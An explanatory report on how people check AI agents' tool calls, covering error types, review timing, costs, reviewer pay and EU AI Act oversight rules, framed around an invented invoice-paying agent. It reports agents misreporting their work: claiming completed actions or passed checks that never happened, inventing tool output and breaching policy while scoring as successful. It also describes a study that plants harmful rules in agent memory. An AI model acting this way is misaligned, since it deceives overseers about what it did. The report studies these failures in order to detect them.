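# Human checking of AI agents' tool use: how much it takes, how it grows, and who does it

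## What has to be checked when an AI agent uses tools

An AI agent is a software system, usually with a large language model at its core, that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools. A tool is an outside function, such as a database query, a web search, a program that runs code or a payment system. Each use of a tool, with the inputs the agent supplies, is a tool call. Some calls only fetch information, while others change a record, send a message or move money. When a company hands such work to an agent, someone has to confirm that the agent chose the right tool and used it correctly.

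Checking an agent's work is usually called verification. It is a judgement that can be wrong. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on coding agents, defines the verifiability of an agent's output as how often a person's verdict on it agrees with the true one. People who judge such work well are expensive, so verification is a staffing problem as well as a technical one.

### An example: paying supplier invoices

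In this invented example, a company's agent processes 10,000 supplier invoices a month. A packaging supplier sends an invoice for $4,800. The agent makes eight tool calls: it opens the invoice file, finds the purchase order, matches the supplier to the company's records, looks up the delivery record, searches for an earlier payment of the same invoice, schedules the payment, reads the payment record back, and writes to the supplier with the payment date.

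Everything the agent does on that invoice, from its arrival to the last message, is one run. The trace is the log of the run, and it contains the model's reasoning, each call, whatever the tool returned, and the final answer. Eight calls is an ordinary length for a run. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports averages of 6.6 to 8.7 calls per run for three models on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop.

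An expert is someone who could process the invoice competently without help. In the example, an expert costs $100 an hour and takes 10 minutes to check one run in full, or $16.67 a run. A checklist reviewer, who answers fixed questions that experts have written, costs $25 an hour. These figures are also invented.

### How tool use goes wrong

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, describes two ways researchers have sorted tool-use errors. One is a list of seven errors, most of them about how the agent forms its calls, and the other has four stages: invoking a tool, specifying its inputs, executing the call and interpreting the output. The seven kinds below draw on both lists and add side effects, which matter a lot when the tool is a payment system.

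| Kind of error | Instance in the invoice run | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent uses the instant-transfer tool when it should schedule the payment for the due date | Final result: the money leaves early |
| Right tool, wrong inputs | It schedules $48,000 for a $4,800 invoice | Final result |
| Misread output | The delivery record shows 60 boxes out of 100, and the agent pays for 100 | Final result, if the checker compares payment with delivery |
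| Invented output | The delivery lookup times out, and the agent reports that the goods arrived | Trace only, if the goods did arrive |
| Needless repetition | It runs the same supplier search six times | Trace only |
| Unwanted side effect | It overwrites the supplier's stored email address | Final result, but in a record that nobody asked it to touch |
| Needed call never made | It never searches for an earlier payment | Trace only, unless the invoice is a duplicate |

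The final result here means the state of the company's records, and the agent's closing message is poor evidence of it. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Cao and colleagues repeatedly found this failure in GPT-5's runs, where the customer confirmed and the agent promised to act but then made no tool call.

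Several entries in the right-hand column depend on luck. An agent that skips the search for earlier payments still gets the right result on every invoice that is not a duplicate. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a similar case from a benchmark, in which a simulated airline customer had seven reservations and wanted the duplicates cancelled. The agent cancelled the correct two and received full marks, though it never looked up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. Tool calls can fail silently, and if one of these had, the customer would still have had a flight she thought she had cancelled.

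An AI agent can reach the right result through a run that broke the rules. Sharma and colleagues found at least one breach of procedure in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score. That figure deserves less weight because the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is old, and the most common breach across all its runs was minor: sending the customer text and calling a tool in the same message. Cao and colleagues used a wider set of tests, checking whether the agent kept to policy, reported data truthfully, did what it claimed, followed the customer's wishes and answered the questions. They counted 27% to 78% of successes as corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. A language model judged the runs. Cao and colleagues then read all 131 airline cases it had marked as corrupt and agreed with about 94% of those verdicts. However, their count treats a small misstatement of policy the same as a forbidden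 refund.

Some agents built on newer models still reach the right result through a series of calls that includes ones the system cannot execute. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on 200 tasks as an agent that follows its own unverified plan. It reached the right final state in 94% of runs, but every call was executable in only 47%. When a second model call vetted the plan first, both figures were 94%. The gap between the two figures therefore depends heavily on how the agent is built, though the benefit of vetting did not carry over consistently to the paper's airline and retail tasks. A rejected call may also do no harm beyond delay.

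Software can catch some of this without human help. Each tool has a schema, a formal description of the inputs it accepts. According to the error classes in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026), a schema check catches a call to a tool that does not exist, a missing or made-up input field, and a value of the wrong type, such as "lots" in place of an amount. It cannot catch inputs that belong to another tool but happen to fit the schema. It also would not stop the $48,000 payment, because $48,000 is a valid amount. The error analysis in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) suggests that models used to struggle mainly with the form of calls and now struggle mainly with their meaning, and that the most common errors are choosing the wrong tool and making redundant calls. If so, the errors left for people to catch are the ones that require judgement.

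Repetition looks like the mildest entry in the table, but its effect depends on which call is repeated. In one run from *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a shopping agent took 13 actions on a task that needs nine and still succeeded, so it only lost time. Cao and colleagues divide an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, and repeating a write can do more harm than repeating a search. If the payment tool is slow to respond and the agent tries again, the supplier may get paid twice.

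### Three checking jobs

"Checking a run" can mean three pieces of work with very different costs.

To confirm the result, a checker compares the payment record and the letter with the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record, without needing to open the trace. Software can do part of the comparison, and a person can do the rest quickly, but this check misses errors that show only in the trace.

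To confirm each step, a checker reads the trace and asks whether the agent needed each call, chose the right tool, gave it the right inputs and understood what came back. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) provides measures for much of this: the share of steps with the right tool, the share of calls with correct inputs, the share of calls that executed, and how often the agent recovered after a tool failed. In the invoice example, the expert spends 10 minutes checking the result and all eight calls, or a little over a minute per call, and there are 80,000 calls a month.

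When a run fails, someone has to find where it went wrong. Suppose the agent wrongly pays the supplier $48,000. It may have misread the invoice, copied the amount from another order, or added a zero when it filled in the payment form, and the company needs to know which before it can fix the problem. One error can also cause others. A tool call made too early may also be missing inputs, so *ToolCritic* (2025), a system for detecting tool-use errors in dialogue, reports only the primary error in a turn. Rezaeian and colleagues record the position of the first call that the system could not execute, which narrows the search when such a call exists, but the $48,000 payment executes normally. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), annotators took 30 to 40 minutes to mark the errors in one trace, though those traces came from research and programming tasks and were far longer than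 the trace of an invoice payment. The 10-minute check does not include this work. The amount of work depends on how many failures people notice, which may be a small fraction of the number of invoices.

### When the check happens

A company can put a check at four points, and each gives the checker something different to look at.

When checking happens before an action, a person approves or refuses the call the agent has proposed. Only two of the eight calls in the invoice run, the payment and the letter, change anything if the agent behaves as intended, so approval can focus on those. A refusal stops a harmful call before it takes effect. However, the agent has to wait for the person, who sees a half-finished run and must either trust the lookups behind the proposed call or check them again.

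A person can redirect the agent during a run. Wang and colleagues argue for "control points", moments when the work could branch or the agent is about to commit to a course of action, so that people don't have to wait until the agent has carried out a plan to accept or reject it. Choosing between two suppliers with nearly identical names would be a sensible control point.

After a run, the checker can read the whole trace, and can review either every run or a random sample whose size depends on how rare faults are. By then, only some of the agent's actions can be undone. Staff who read the trace on Wednesday can cancel a payment scheduled for Friday, but they cannot recall a letter the agent has already sent.

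Before deployment, a team runs the agent on test invoices with known answers. The team has to repeat this for each new version of the agent but not for each invoice, which makes it attractive at high volume. But an agent's results vary between attempts. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of attempts but in all four attempts on only 58% of tasks, so passing a test once doesn't show that the agent will pass it reliably. Anthropic therefore treats such tests as one source of evidence alongside monitoring of the agent in use.

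Automated checks can run at more than one of these points. The executability test of Rezaeian and colleagues works on a finished log. Where the system exposes the necessary information, the test can also run after each proposed call and flag a bad one for a person to review before the damage spreads.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Whoever does the checking, and whenever, two numbers describe how well it goes. The catch rate is the share of truly faulty runs that the checker marks as faulty; statisticians call it sensitivity. The false alarm rate is the share of correct runs that the checker marks as faulty. Suppose 200 of the month's 10,000 invoice runs contain a fault, and a checker goes through all of them with these results (again invented):

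| | Marked faulty | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly faulty | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Truly correct | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

The catch rate is 150 out of 200, or 75%, and the false alarm rate is 490 out of 9,800, or 5%. Because correct runs far outnumber incorrect ones, even this low false alarm rate means that more than three-quarters of the marked runs are fine. An expert who spends 10 minutes on each of the 490 false alarms needs about 82 hours, which costs about $8,200.

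Accuracy alone does not show all this. The checker in the table is right about 94.6% of runs, while a checker who passed every run unread would be right about 98% and catch nothing.

Published figures need some care because authors differ on what they count. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, compared automatic checks of web agents with expert verdicts and reported a recall of 55.9% for the rule-based checks that benchmarks commonly use. Recall here is the share of successful runs that the rules recognised as successful, although the term often means the share of failures caught. The rules wrongly failed the other 44.1% of successful runs, which is a false alarm rate. Sharma and colleagues reported a catch rate of 48% at one setting, where a language model scored runs against rules from the agent's instructions and flagged that share of the runs that had failed the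 benchmark's own test of the outcome.

### What a full check would cost

If an expert spent the full 10 minutes on every invoice run, the month's checking would take about 1,667 hours, the full-time work of more than ten people, and cost about $167,000. The same hours at the checklist reviewer's rate would cost about $42,000, but the reviewer might work more slowly or catch fewer errors. A company in this position has to work out how much expert time the checking needs, how that time grows when 10,000 invoices become 100,000, and who should do the work.

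## Who checks agents' work today

Most teams that run agents seem to rely on people for at least part of the checking. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams whose agents had real users. They also analysed 86 of 306 responses to an online survey, those that concerned agents in production or in a pilot. When asked how they evaluate their agents, 74% of survey respondents named human checking, 52% automated judges (language models that decide whether a run was correct) and 42% rules written in software. Respondents could choose several methods, and 39% combined people with an automated judge.

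Only 31 people answered the question behind those percentages, so 74% means 23 people, and sampling error alone could move the figure by about 15 points in either direction. Pan and colleagues found respondents through AI events, social media and their own professional networks, and they warn against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The data date from April to November 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, so companies with today's models may leave agents alone for longer.

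According to the paper's abstract, 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but the question allowed several answers, so it can't show which method respondents relied on most. A team that reads 20 runs before launch and one that approves every payment would both have chosen human checking. chiefmartec, a sponsored marketing newsletter, similarly contrasts a summer intern who spends 15 seconds ticking a box with a specialist who spends 45 minutes on a hard decision. At the rates in the invoice example, the intern's check would cost about 10 cents and the specialist's $75.

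### Experts approving what an agent proposes

At one company in the interviews, an agent investigates failures in live software. It can read the company's systems but not change them, so it writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and an engineer decides whether to carry out the plan. Six of the 20 teams limit their agents to reading in this way.

Another team's agent helps nurses and other clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. An automated judge scores its confidence in each response. Experts review the low-confidence cases and a random share of the high-confidence ones. Without that random share, the team might discover a high-confidence mistake only after losing money or after a patient's approval came late. All the interviewed teams that used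 automated judges also used human review.

A team that moves code to new software versions can rely less on human checking. Its agent works in a copy of the live system, and the team merges a change only after software has verified it. Pan and colleagues treat coding as a rare case because most other kinds of work lack quick automated checks like compilers and test suites.

Agents in the survey also worked in short stretches. Of 60 respondents, 68% reported that their agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% reported fewer than five. The invoice run's eight calls would fall within the 10-step limit if each call counts as a step.

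Pan and colleagues list domain experts, operators and end users as the people who validate outputs, but give no separate figures for them. These groups overlap in practice, since 52% of the agents serve the company's own employees, and the end user may well be an engineer or a nurse who could do the task unaided. The survey doesn't show how much of the checking lower-paid staff already do.

### Staffing, pay and workload

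The person who gives an agent its task often also checks the result. Entrepreneur's *Workers Are Managing AI Bots*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, describes Daytona, a 30-person start-up whose engineers no longer write code. According to the chief executive, each of the 16 engineers oversees about five agents. Sinda Khenine, an engineer at Electrolux who also manages people, told Business Insider that overseeing agents can be more demanding than managing people, because agents need extensive setup and continued attention. The article also claims that employees more broadly take on such work without a raise or a new title. If so, part of the cost of checking is hidden in the salaries companies pay for engineering or design.

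Some survey evidence supports this, but it is weak. An opinion essay in Social Europe cites a poll of more than 2,000 American workers in which 57% of managers said they had fixed or redone a colleague's work because the colleague had relied too much on AI. The essay does not identify the pollster, and the question covered AI-assisted work in general, not just agents' work.

Operations staff check agents that act on a company's behalf. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the chief AI officer of Cognizant, an IT services company, says people there must sign off on transactions that internal agents initiate, for reasons such as legal review, regulation or ethics. As Cognizant comes to trust the agents more, it lets them complete more transactions alone, and it sometimes has a second agent decide when a person must look. The article gives no figures for how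 many errors the sign-off catches. It also cites a Deloitte survey in which 21% of respondents said they had a mature model for governing agents. That figure deserves little weight because respondents rated themselves and Deloitte sells advice on the subject.

Reading everything is practical when each item is short. In 2023 the Norwegian newspaper VG published an AI-written summary reporting that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot, when he had posed as a Viking for a photographer. The Social Europe essay, whose writer works with several newspapers, reports that an editor at each of them now reads every summary before publication. An editor can compare a summary with the article below it much faster than an expert can work through a trace.

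Contracted reviewers form a separate market. Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to train and assess AI models, hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Many are specialists, and Mint's *Job apocalypse?* describes a shift from low-paid workers who tagged images to experts in finance, law and medicine. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* gives further pay rates. AITraining.jobs' *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI, up to $100/hr* advertises work checking the software changes that coding agents make.

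| Work | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning and rating videos | up to $45 | Mint |
| Reviewing AI search output as a generalist | $50 | CBS News |
| Checking coding agents' changes | up to $100 | AITraining.jobs |
| Average for Mercor's contractors | $90 or $105 | Mint and CBS News |
| Dermatology | up to $250 | Mint |
| Psychiatry | up to $350 | CBS News |

These rates come from Mercor and job adverts, and an "up to" figure doesn't show what reviewers typically earn. Even so, the gap between general and specialist reviewers is wide. The generalist earns about half of Mercor's average and a seventh of the top psychiatry rate, so the four-to-one ratio in the invoice example is plausible. However, the generalist's $50 is twice the invented rate for a checklist reviewer, and none of these sources gives pay for outsourced reviewers in low-wage countries, where a company might well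 look for cheap checking. Most of this work also happens while AI developers are training and testing models, so the rates are a poor guide to what companies pay people to check live runs.

People paid to critique an AI's work may use AI to do it. Mercor has caught some of its contractors doing this, which is partly why it requires contractors to install time-tracking software.

Customer-service staff increasingly take cases that a machine could not settle. IKEA introduced a customer-service bot in 2021, and the Social Europe essay reports that it now handles nearly three-quarters of the customers who use it. IKEA retrained its 8,500 call-centre workers over two years to deal with the hard cases and to sell interior design by video. These workers are only a partial check on the bot, though the essay calls them "the check". They see a case only when the bot passes it on or the customer complains,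 so they may never see a wrong answer that the customer believes.

This arrangement also raises a training problem. Fern Halper, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that agents are taking over much of the work that used to teach junior staff a process, so fewer people will acquire the knowledge needed to handle difficult exceptions. She offers no measurements, but the concern applies to any company that expects its checklist reviewers to become experts.

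Research on new jobs has so far focused more on the people who write the rules than on those who check agents' work. A study of 50 IT jobs by the AI Workforce Consortium, which the network-equipment maker Cisco leads, found the fastest growth among specialists in AI risk and governance, Mint reports. Cisco has a commercial interest in the field, and such specialists may never read a trace. Neither the study nor the press reports include the number of runs one person checks in a day, which a company would need to plan its staffing.

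### What EU law asks of a human overseer

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the people who oversee AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm summary *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from Cuatrecasas, one list of these systems covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. *Digital omnibus on AI*, from the law firm Cobalt, gives recruitment and creditworthiness assessment as examples. A second list covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. An agent that pays supplier invoices appears to fit neither list, so these requirements would not stop a company from having checklist reviewers oversee it. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers would normally fall under the requirements.

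Article 14 concerns the design of the system. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must deliver a high-risk system in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override a result and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

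Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act.

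Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for the listed fields from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the wording of the two articles. A system already in use before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

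A weaker duty already applies to all AI systems, including the invoice agent. Under Article 4, companies must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems. Since the Omnibus, they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. The more specific duty on competence and training remains for high-risk systems, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out.

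Articles 14 and 26 do not reserve oversight for senior or well-paid staff. The word "necessary" suggests that a simple checking task needs less competence than a hard one, and Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources. A bank could therefore have trained reviewers check a credit agent's routine runs against an expert's checklist. The reviewers would need to understand the agent's known weaknesses, be able to hold back a decision that looks wrong, and have an expert to consult.

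The arrangement is hard to defend if reviewers can only answer the fixed questions. Suppose the checklist asks whether the agent retrieved the applicant's latest payslip, and a reviewer notices that the payslip belongs to someone else with the same name. If the reviewer can neither record this on the form nor stop the decision, they lack the authority that Article 26 requires. If a quota leaves them no time to look beyond the form, they may also lack the necessary support.

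The bank might reply that an expert is the overseer and the reviewers only assist. The articles do not clearly rule this out. But the expert would then have to monitor the system properly, which is hard for someone who sees only the runs that reviewers escalate. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on both articles, and these may clarify how much competence is enough.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must confirm it separately. Two reviewers who approved the match without understanding it would not meet this requirement. National or EU law can waive the requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

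### When a junior reviewer approves an error

If a junior reviewer approves a $48,000 payment on a $4,800 invoice, the supplier and the bank will deal with the company, regardless of whose name is in the approval log.

Under the AI Act, the company would also normally be responsible for a high-risk system. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains that the Act defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority" and counts deployers among the "operators" of a system. The amended Act directs member states to set penalties for infringements by operators. An employee who clicks "approve" is normally using the system under the employer's authority, so any fine would go to the employer.

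A company would breach Article 26 by giving oversight to somebody without the necessary competence, training, authority or support. A missed error is not in itself a breach, since competent overseers miss errors too, but a serious mistake by a junior could well prompt an authority to ask how the overseer was chosen and supported. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that how far the overseer followed the provider's instructions will count if the system causes harm and someone questions compliance. A company that relies on checklist reviewers therefore has good reason to keep records of their training and to store their answers with the trace.

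Contracts and national rules, not the Act, will determine whether an injured customer receives compensation and whether the employer may discipline the reviewer.

Inside a company, the person who approved an agent's action can still be blamed for it. Employees who check AI-generated work often remain accountable for everything their company publishes or sells, according to Entrepreneur. *Your Boss Loves AI* (Torres, 2026) summarises a column by the technology critic Cory Doctorow, who calls such workers "reverse centaurs", meaning that the AI does the work and they answer for errors they were not equipped to prevent. Doctorow argues that people cannot fully verify an AI's output without more or less redoing the work. That is too strong for the invoice amount, which a reviewer can compare with the payment in seconds, but it is closer to the truth for errors that show only in the trace.

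Dan Leiva, a consultant, told TechTarget that companies should name the person responsible for a decision and let that person object without penalty. But only one of 29 respondents to Pan and colleagues ranked transparency and governance, the category that includes accountability, as their greatest challenge, though a low rank may only mean that other problems were worse.

In the invoice case, who deserves the blame depends on what the company asked the reviewer to do. If the checklist didn't include comparing the payment with the invoice, the expert who wrote it and the manager who adopted it are at fault. If it did, and the reviewer ticked "yes" without looking, the reviewer is partly at fault, and so is a manager who allowed only 20 seconds per invoice.

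## The case for expert review of every run

Having an expert read every run is the most thorough way to check an agent, but also the most expensive. Anyone who argues for it has to show that cheaper safeguards, such as testing the agent's tools in advance, miss too much.

### Why testing the tools is not enough

Once laboratory staff have validated an analyser against reference standards, they stop checking it at every use. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, an article for pathologists, point out that this works only when the machine has a fixed task and the validation data represent that task. The same process can work for a tool with a fixed job, such as a database query or an image-analysis model, but not for the agent's choice of which tool to call and with which inputs, because an agent that works on research questions gets a different task every time.

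In the invoice example, the company could test the delivery lookup on 1,000 known deliveries and the payment tool on 1,000 dummy payments, and both might pass every test. The agent could still read a delivery record showing 60 boxes and pay for 100. Both tools would have worked correctly, but the agent would have given the payment tool the wrong amount.

According to Lotz and Wenzel, once an agent combines information from several databases or clinical systems, a person has to judge such choices because nobody has criteria that would let software mark them right or wrong. That claim is too strong for invoices, since a short program can multiply the boxes delivered by the unit price and compare the result with the payment. However, someone has to think of each rule beforehand, and bills keep varying. One supplier requires a deposit, for example, and another deducts last month's credit note.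 An expert can handle a case that nobody foresaw.

Testing the whole agent before deployment helps more, particularly when its job is as narrow as paying invoices. But a test gives only an average fault rate. If 2% of test runs contain a fault, the company can expect about 200 faulty runs among next month's 10,000, without knowing which ones.

Some of those runs will look fine to anyone who doesn't know the work. Lotz and Wenzel write that language models that search the web rarely invent references, but often cite a real and relevant source that does not support the claim. Research they cite found this problem in roughly a quarter to a half of citations. A checker who confirms only that the source exists will pass all of these citations.

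Coding agents make similar mistakes. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) had a language model review each session in a benchmark of Java programming sessions. It criticised GPT-5.5 for running tests that did not cover the code it had changed, and for declaring a task done without reproducing the failure. The log of such a session can end with passing tests, and it takes a programmer to ask what those tests covered. Catching other faults took patience more than expertise. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview sometimes reported that all checks had passed when the log recorded failures. Some of these criticisms may be mistaken, since a language model wrote the reviews.

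Rare errors can also do the most damage. In TRAIL, the set of labelled traces from 2025, Deshpande and colleagues found that badly formatted output and ignored instructions made up 42% of all errors. Many errors of this general type had little impact. Outside services failed much less often, but agents had more trouble recovering from those failures than from a misread tool output. Deshpande and colleagues therefore consider the infrequent kinds of error the most important to find.

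Reading everything makes most sense when one error can affect many later runs. In *VerificAgent*, Nguyen, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied agents that write notes on what they have learned and follow them in later tasks. The team tried 60 times to plant a harmful instruction in the notes. Automated filters stopped 47 attempts, and human reviewers removed the other 13 instructions, including a rule never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files. A reviewer who read a random half of the notes would have missed six or seven of those 13 on average. But a rule that blunt is easier to notice than an accidental error in the middle of a long run.

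Lotz and Wenzel also argue that only a person who can check a result can take responsibility for it, and that somebody who has never designed an analysis cannot judge whether an agent is doing one properly. They read the EU's AI Act as requiring a pathologist to validate an AI system's output before clinical use, although Article 14 does not name any profession.

Yet they don't recommend that experts read every trace. They write that people ought to read everything critically but hardly have the time, and that the traces of complex agents are usually too long for human review. The reasoning in a trace may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer, so an expert could read all of it and still be misled.

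### What close reading took in TRAIL

Deshpande and colleagues describe in detail what it takes to read traces closely. They collected 148 traces from agents that answered research questions or fixed software bugs. Four annotators with backgrounds in software engineering and log debugging went through each trace step by step, where a step is one output from the model or one response from a tool. When a step contained an error, the annotator marked its position, chose a category from a fixed list, gave the evidence, described the problem and rated its impact as low, medium or high. At the end, the annotator scored the whole trace for planning, instruction following, security and reliability.

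The annotators found 841 errors, an average of between five and six per trace, and only four traces had none. That rate is not a good estimate for a company's own agent, because the models date from early 2025 and the team had added restrictions to the programming agent's instructions to provoke mistakes. The team wanted the labels for testing automated judges, which did badly when compared with them.

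An annotator needed about 30 minutes for a research trace and 40 for a programming trace. Four machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds. Deshpande and colleagues put the total at about 110 minutes for a research trace and 120 for a programming trace, which implies roughly 20 minutes per round.

Even 40 minutes is far too short to read everything. The raw log of a programming trace averaged about 617,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), as much text as several novels. Such logs usually repeat a lot, because each model call records the conversation so far, but the annotators must still have skimmed. They also didn't check facts outside the trace, which, according to the paper, would have taken longer. An expert who checked an invoice this way would trust the log's copy of the delivery record without opening the record itself.

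When the researchers reviewed 63 traces, they changed the labels on 62 of 1,141 steps, or between 5% and 6% for each type of task. This is weaker evidence of strong agreement than Deshpande and colleagues suggest, because only 29% of all steps in the data contained an error, and people easily agree about a step where nothing went wrong. If the reviewed traces were typical, there was nearly one change for every five faulty steps. Reviewers who start from somebody else's labels may also leave doubtful ones unchanged.

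The annotators earned $12.66 per trace, or about $19 to $25 an hour. The paper calls them experts, but their pay is close to the hypothetical $25 rate for a checklist reviewer and at most about half the $50 that a generalist can earn for reviewing AI search output.

TRAIL therefore already used two tiers of reviewers. Modestly paid annotators labelled each step from a fixed list of errors, and researchers with more specialised knowledge checked the labels. The researchers' rounds took about 80 of the 110 to 120 minutes per trace. That total covers both tiers, so advocates of full expert review can't treat it as the time one expert needs for one trace. TRAIL also doesn't show that low-paid staff from any background could do the labelling, since its annotators knew software and worked on software logs.

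### Why other reviews took seconds or hours

Reviewers in other projects spent anything from eight seconds to three hours on an item, largely because they were doing different jobs.

The shortest times come from Nguyen and colleagues, who asked experienced annotators to check ten sets of 50 notes from an agent's memory. Checking a set took about 60 minutes in a spreadsheet and about 7 minutes with a tool that highlighted suspicious phrases and let the annotator accept or edit a note with one click. Each note is a short general rule, such as using PowerPoint's slide sorter to move around a presentation, and someone who knows PowerPoint can judge that rule without knowing what the agent did on any particular day. This internal study measured speed, not whether annotators missed more when they worked faster.

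For *Agent-X* (Ashraf, Saqib and colleagues, 2025), a model drafted questions about images and videos, along with worked solutions that used tools. Annotators corrected errors such as wrong tool choices and discarded unsuitable tasks, which left 828 of 1,021. The work took about 50 hours per annotator. The paper mentions four annotators, and if they did all of it, each finished task took about 15 minutes of their combined time. That includes work on the question and answer as well as the solution, but the solutions averaged only three steps.

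Runs have become much longer since then, at least in programming. The 1,794 coding runs in *Failure as a Process* (2026) averaged about 35 steps, compared with 13 in TRAIL, and the paper calls purely manual annotation "prohibitively expensive". Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, which saved the human annotators some writing, but two people still independently read each of the 1,184 failed runs in full and settled every label.

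*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest match to a business agent. Three annotators, each with more than ten years' experience in data science and language processing, reviewed runs in which a language model had already flagged possible errors. They took about 20 minutes on a retail customer-service run and 30 on a data-science run. They could see the whole run but judged only the flagged steps, and they also assessed whether the model had given a good reason for each flag. The study excluded runs without flags because reviewing them would have meant doing the entire evaluation from scratch.

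In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers needed only 8 to 12 minutes to review each run of an industrial agent. They were looking for one kind of fault, invented information. They also had a language model's verdict on each run and its guess at where the fault lay.

*AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for automated judges of long computer tasks, is at the other extreme. Its figures come from the vendor that supplied the staff. A first review took 1.7 hours per task, sorting the mistakes took another 15 minutes, and a second-stage review took 1.2 hours. People, not agents, performed these tasks, and the screen recordings average only about 12 minutes. Reviewers probably spent much of their time checking whether the tasks themselves met the benchmark's rules, so the figures are weak evidence of how long an expert would need to review an agent's run. But review can take far longer than planned.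 The whole project took about 6,080 hours against an estimate of 1,960, because the team added review passes while it was calibrating the work.

| Source | What people checked | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | A short note in an agent's memory | 8 seconds with a tool, 72 seconds in a spreadsheet |
| *Beyond Final Answers* | An industrial run, for invented information, with a model's verdict supplied | 8 to 12 minutes |
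| Ashraf and colleagues | A drafted question, answer and three-step solution | about 15 minutes (estimate) |
| Pisupati and colleagues | Flagged steps in a customer-service or data-science run | 20 or 30 minutes |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Every step of a research or programming run | 30 or 40 minutes, or 110 to 120 with four review rounds |
| *AgentHorizon* | A person's recorded computer task | 1.7 hours, or 3.15 with later stages |

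None of these teams timed an expert reading a finished business run and deciding whether to accept it, which should take less time than labelling every error. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports 68 minutes per case, but its three experts were comparing rival plans for evaluating an agent, along with the code for each plan.

Extra time does not guarantee a firm answer either. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer-science students searched long failed runs for the step that caused the failure. Two students given the same run named the same step only 40% of the time. Podivilov and colleagues call human annotation of long coding runs "exhausting and error-prone", though they base this on small, informal trials.

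### What full review would cost

The expert in the invoice example takes 10 minutes per run, so reviewing 10,000 runs a month takes 1,667 hours and costs about $167,000. Ten minutes is reasonable for eight calls to familiar tools, and an expert who sees hundreds of similar invoices will get quicker. But ten minutes is half the time that Pisupati and colleagues report for customer-service runs with the suspect steps already flagged. The table shows how much the cost depends on the time per run, with everyone's time priced at the expert's $100 an hour.

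| Time per run | Where the time comes from | Hours a month | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Invoice example | 1,667 | $167,000 |
| 20 minutes | Pisupati and colleagues, customer service | 3,333 | $333,000 |
| 30 minutes | Deshpande and colleagues, one pass over a research trace | 5,000 | $500,000 |
| 110 minutes | The same trace with four review rounds | 18,333 | $1.8 million |

At these prices, doing the work by hand may be cheaper. If an expert can process an invoice in eight minutes, a company that pays for a ten-minute review of the agent's version loses money on every invoice, even before paying for the agent. If the ten-minute review finds a fault in 2% of runs and the expert redoes those invoices from the start, the agent saves expert time only when an invoice takes more than about 10.2 minutes by hand.

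Nguyen and colleagues start from the principle that checking a solution is often easier than producing one. This holds for a bug fix that comes with good tests, but less well when the checker has to repeat the agent's lookups. To check whether the agent misread the delivery record, for example, the expert has to open it, which is part of processing the invoice.

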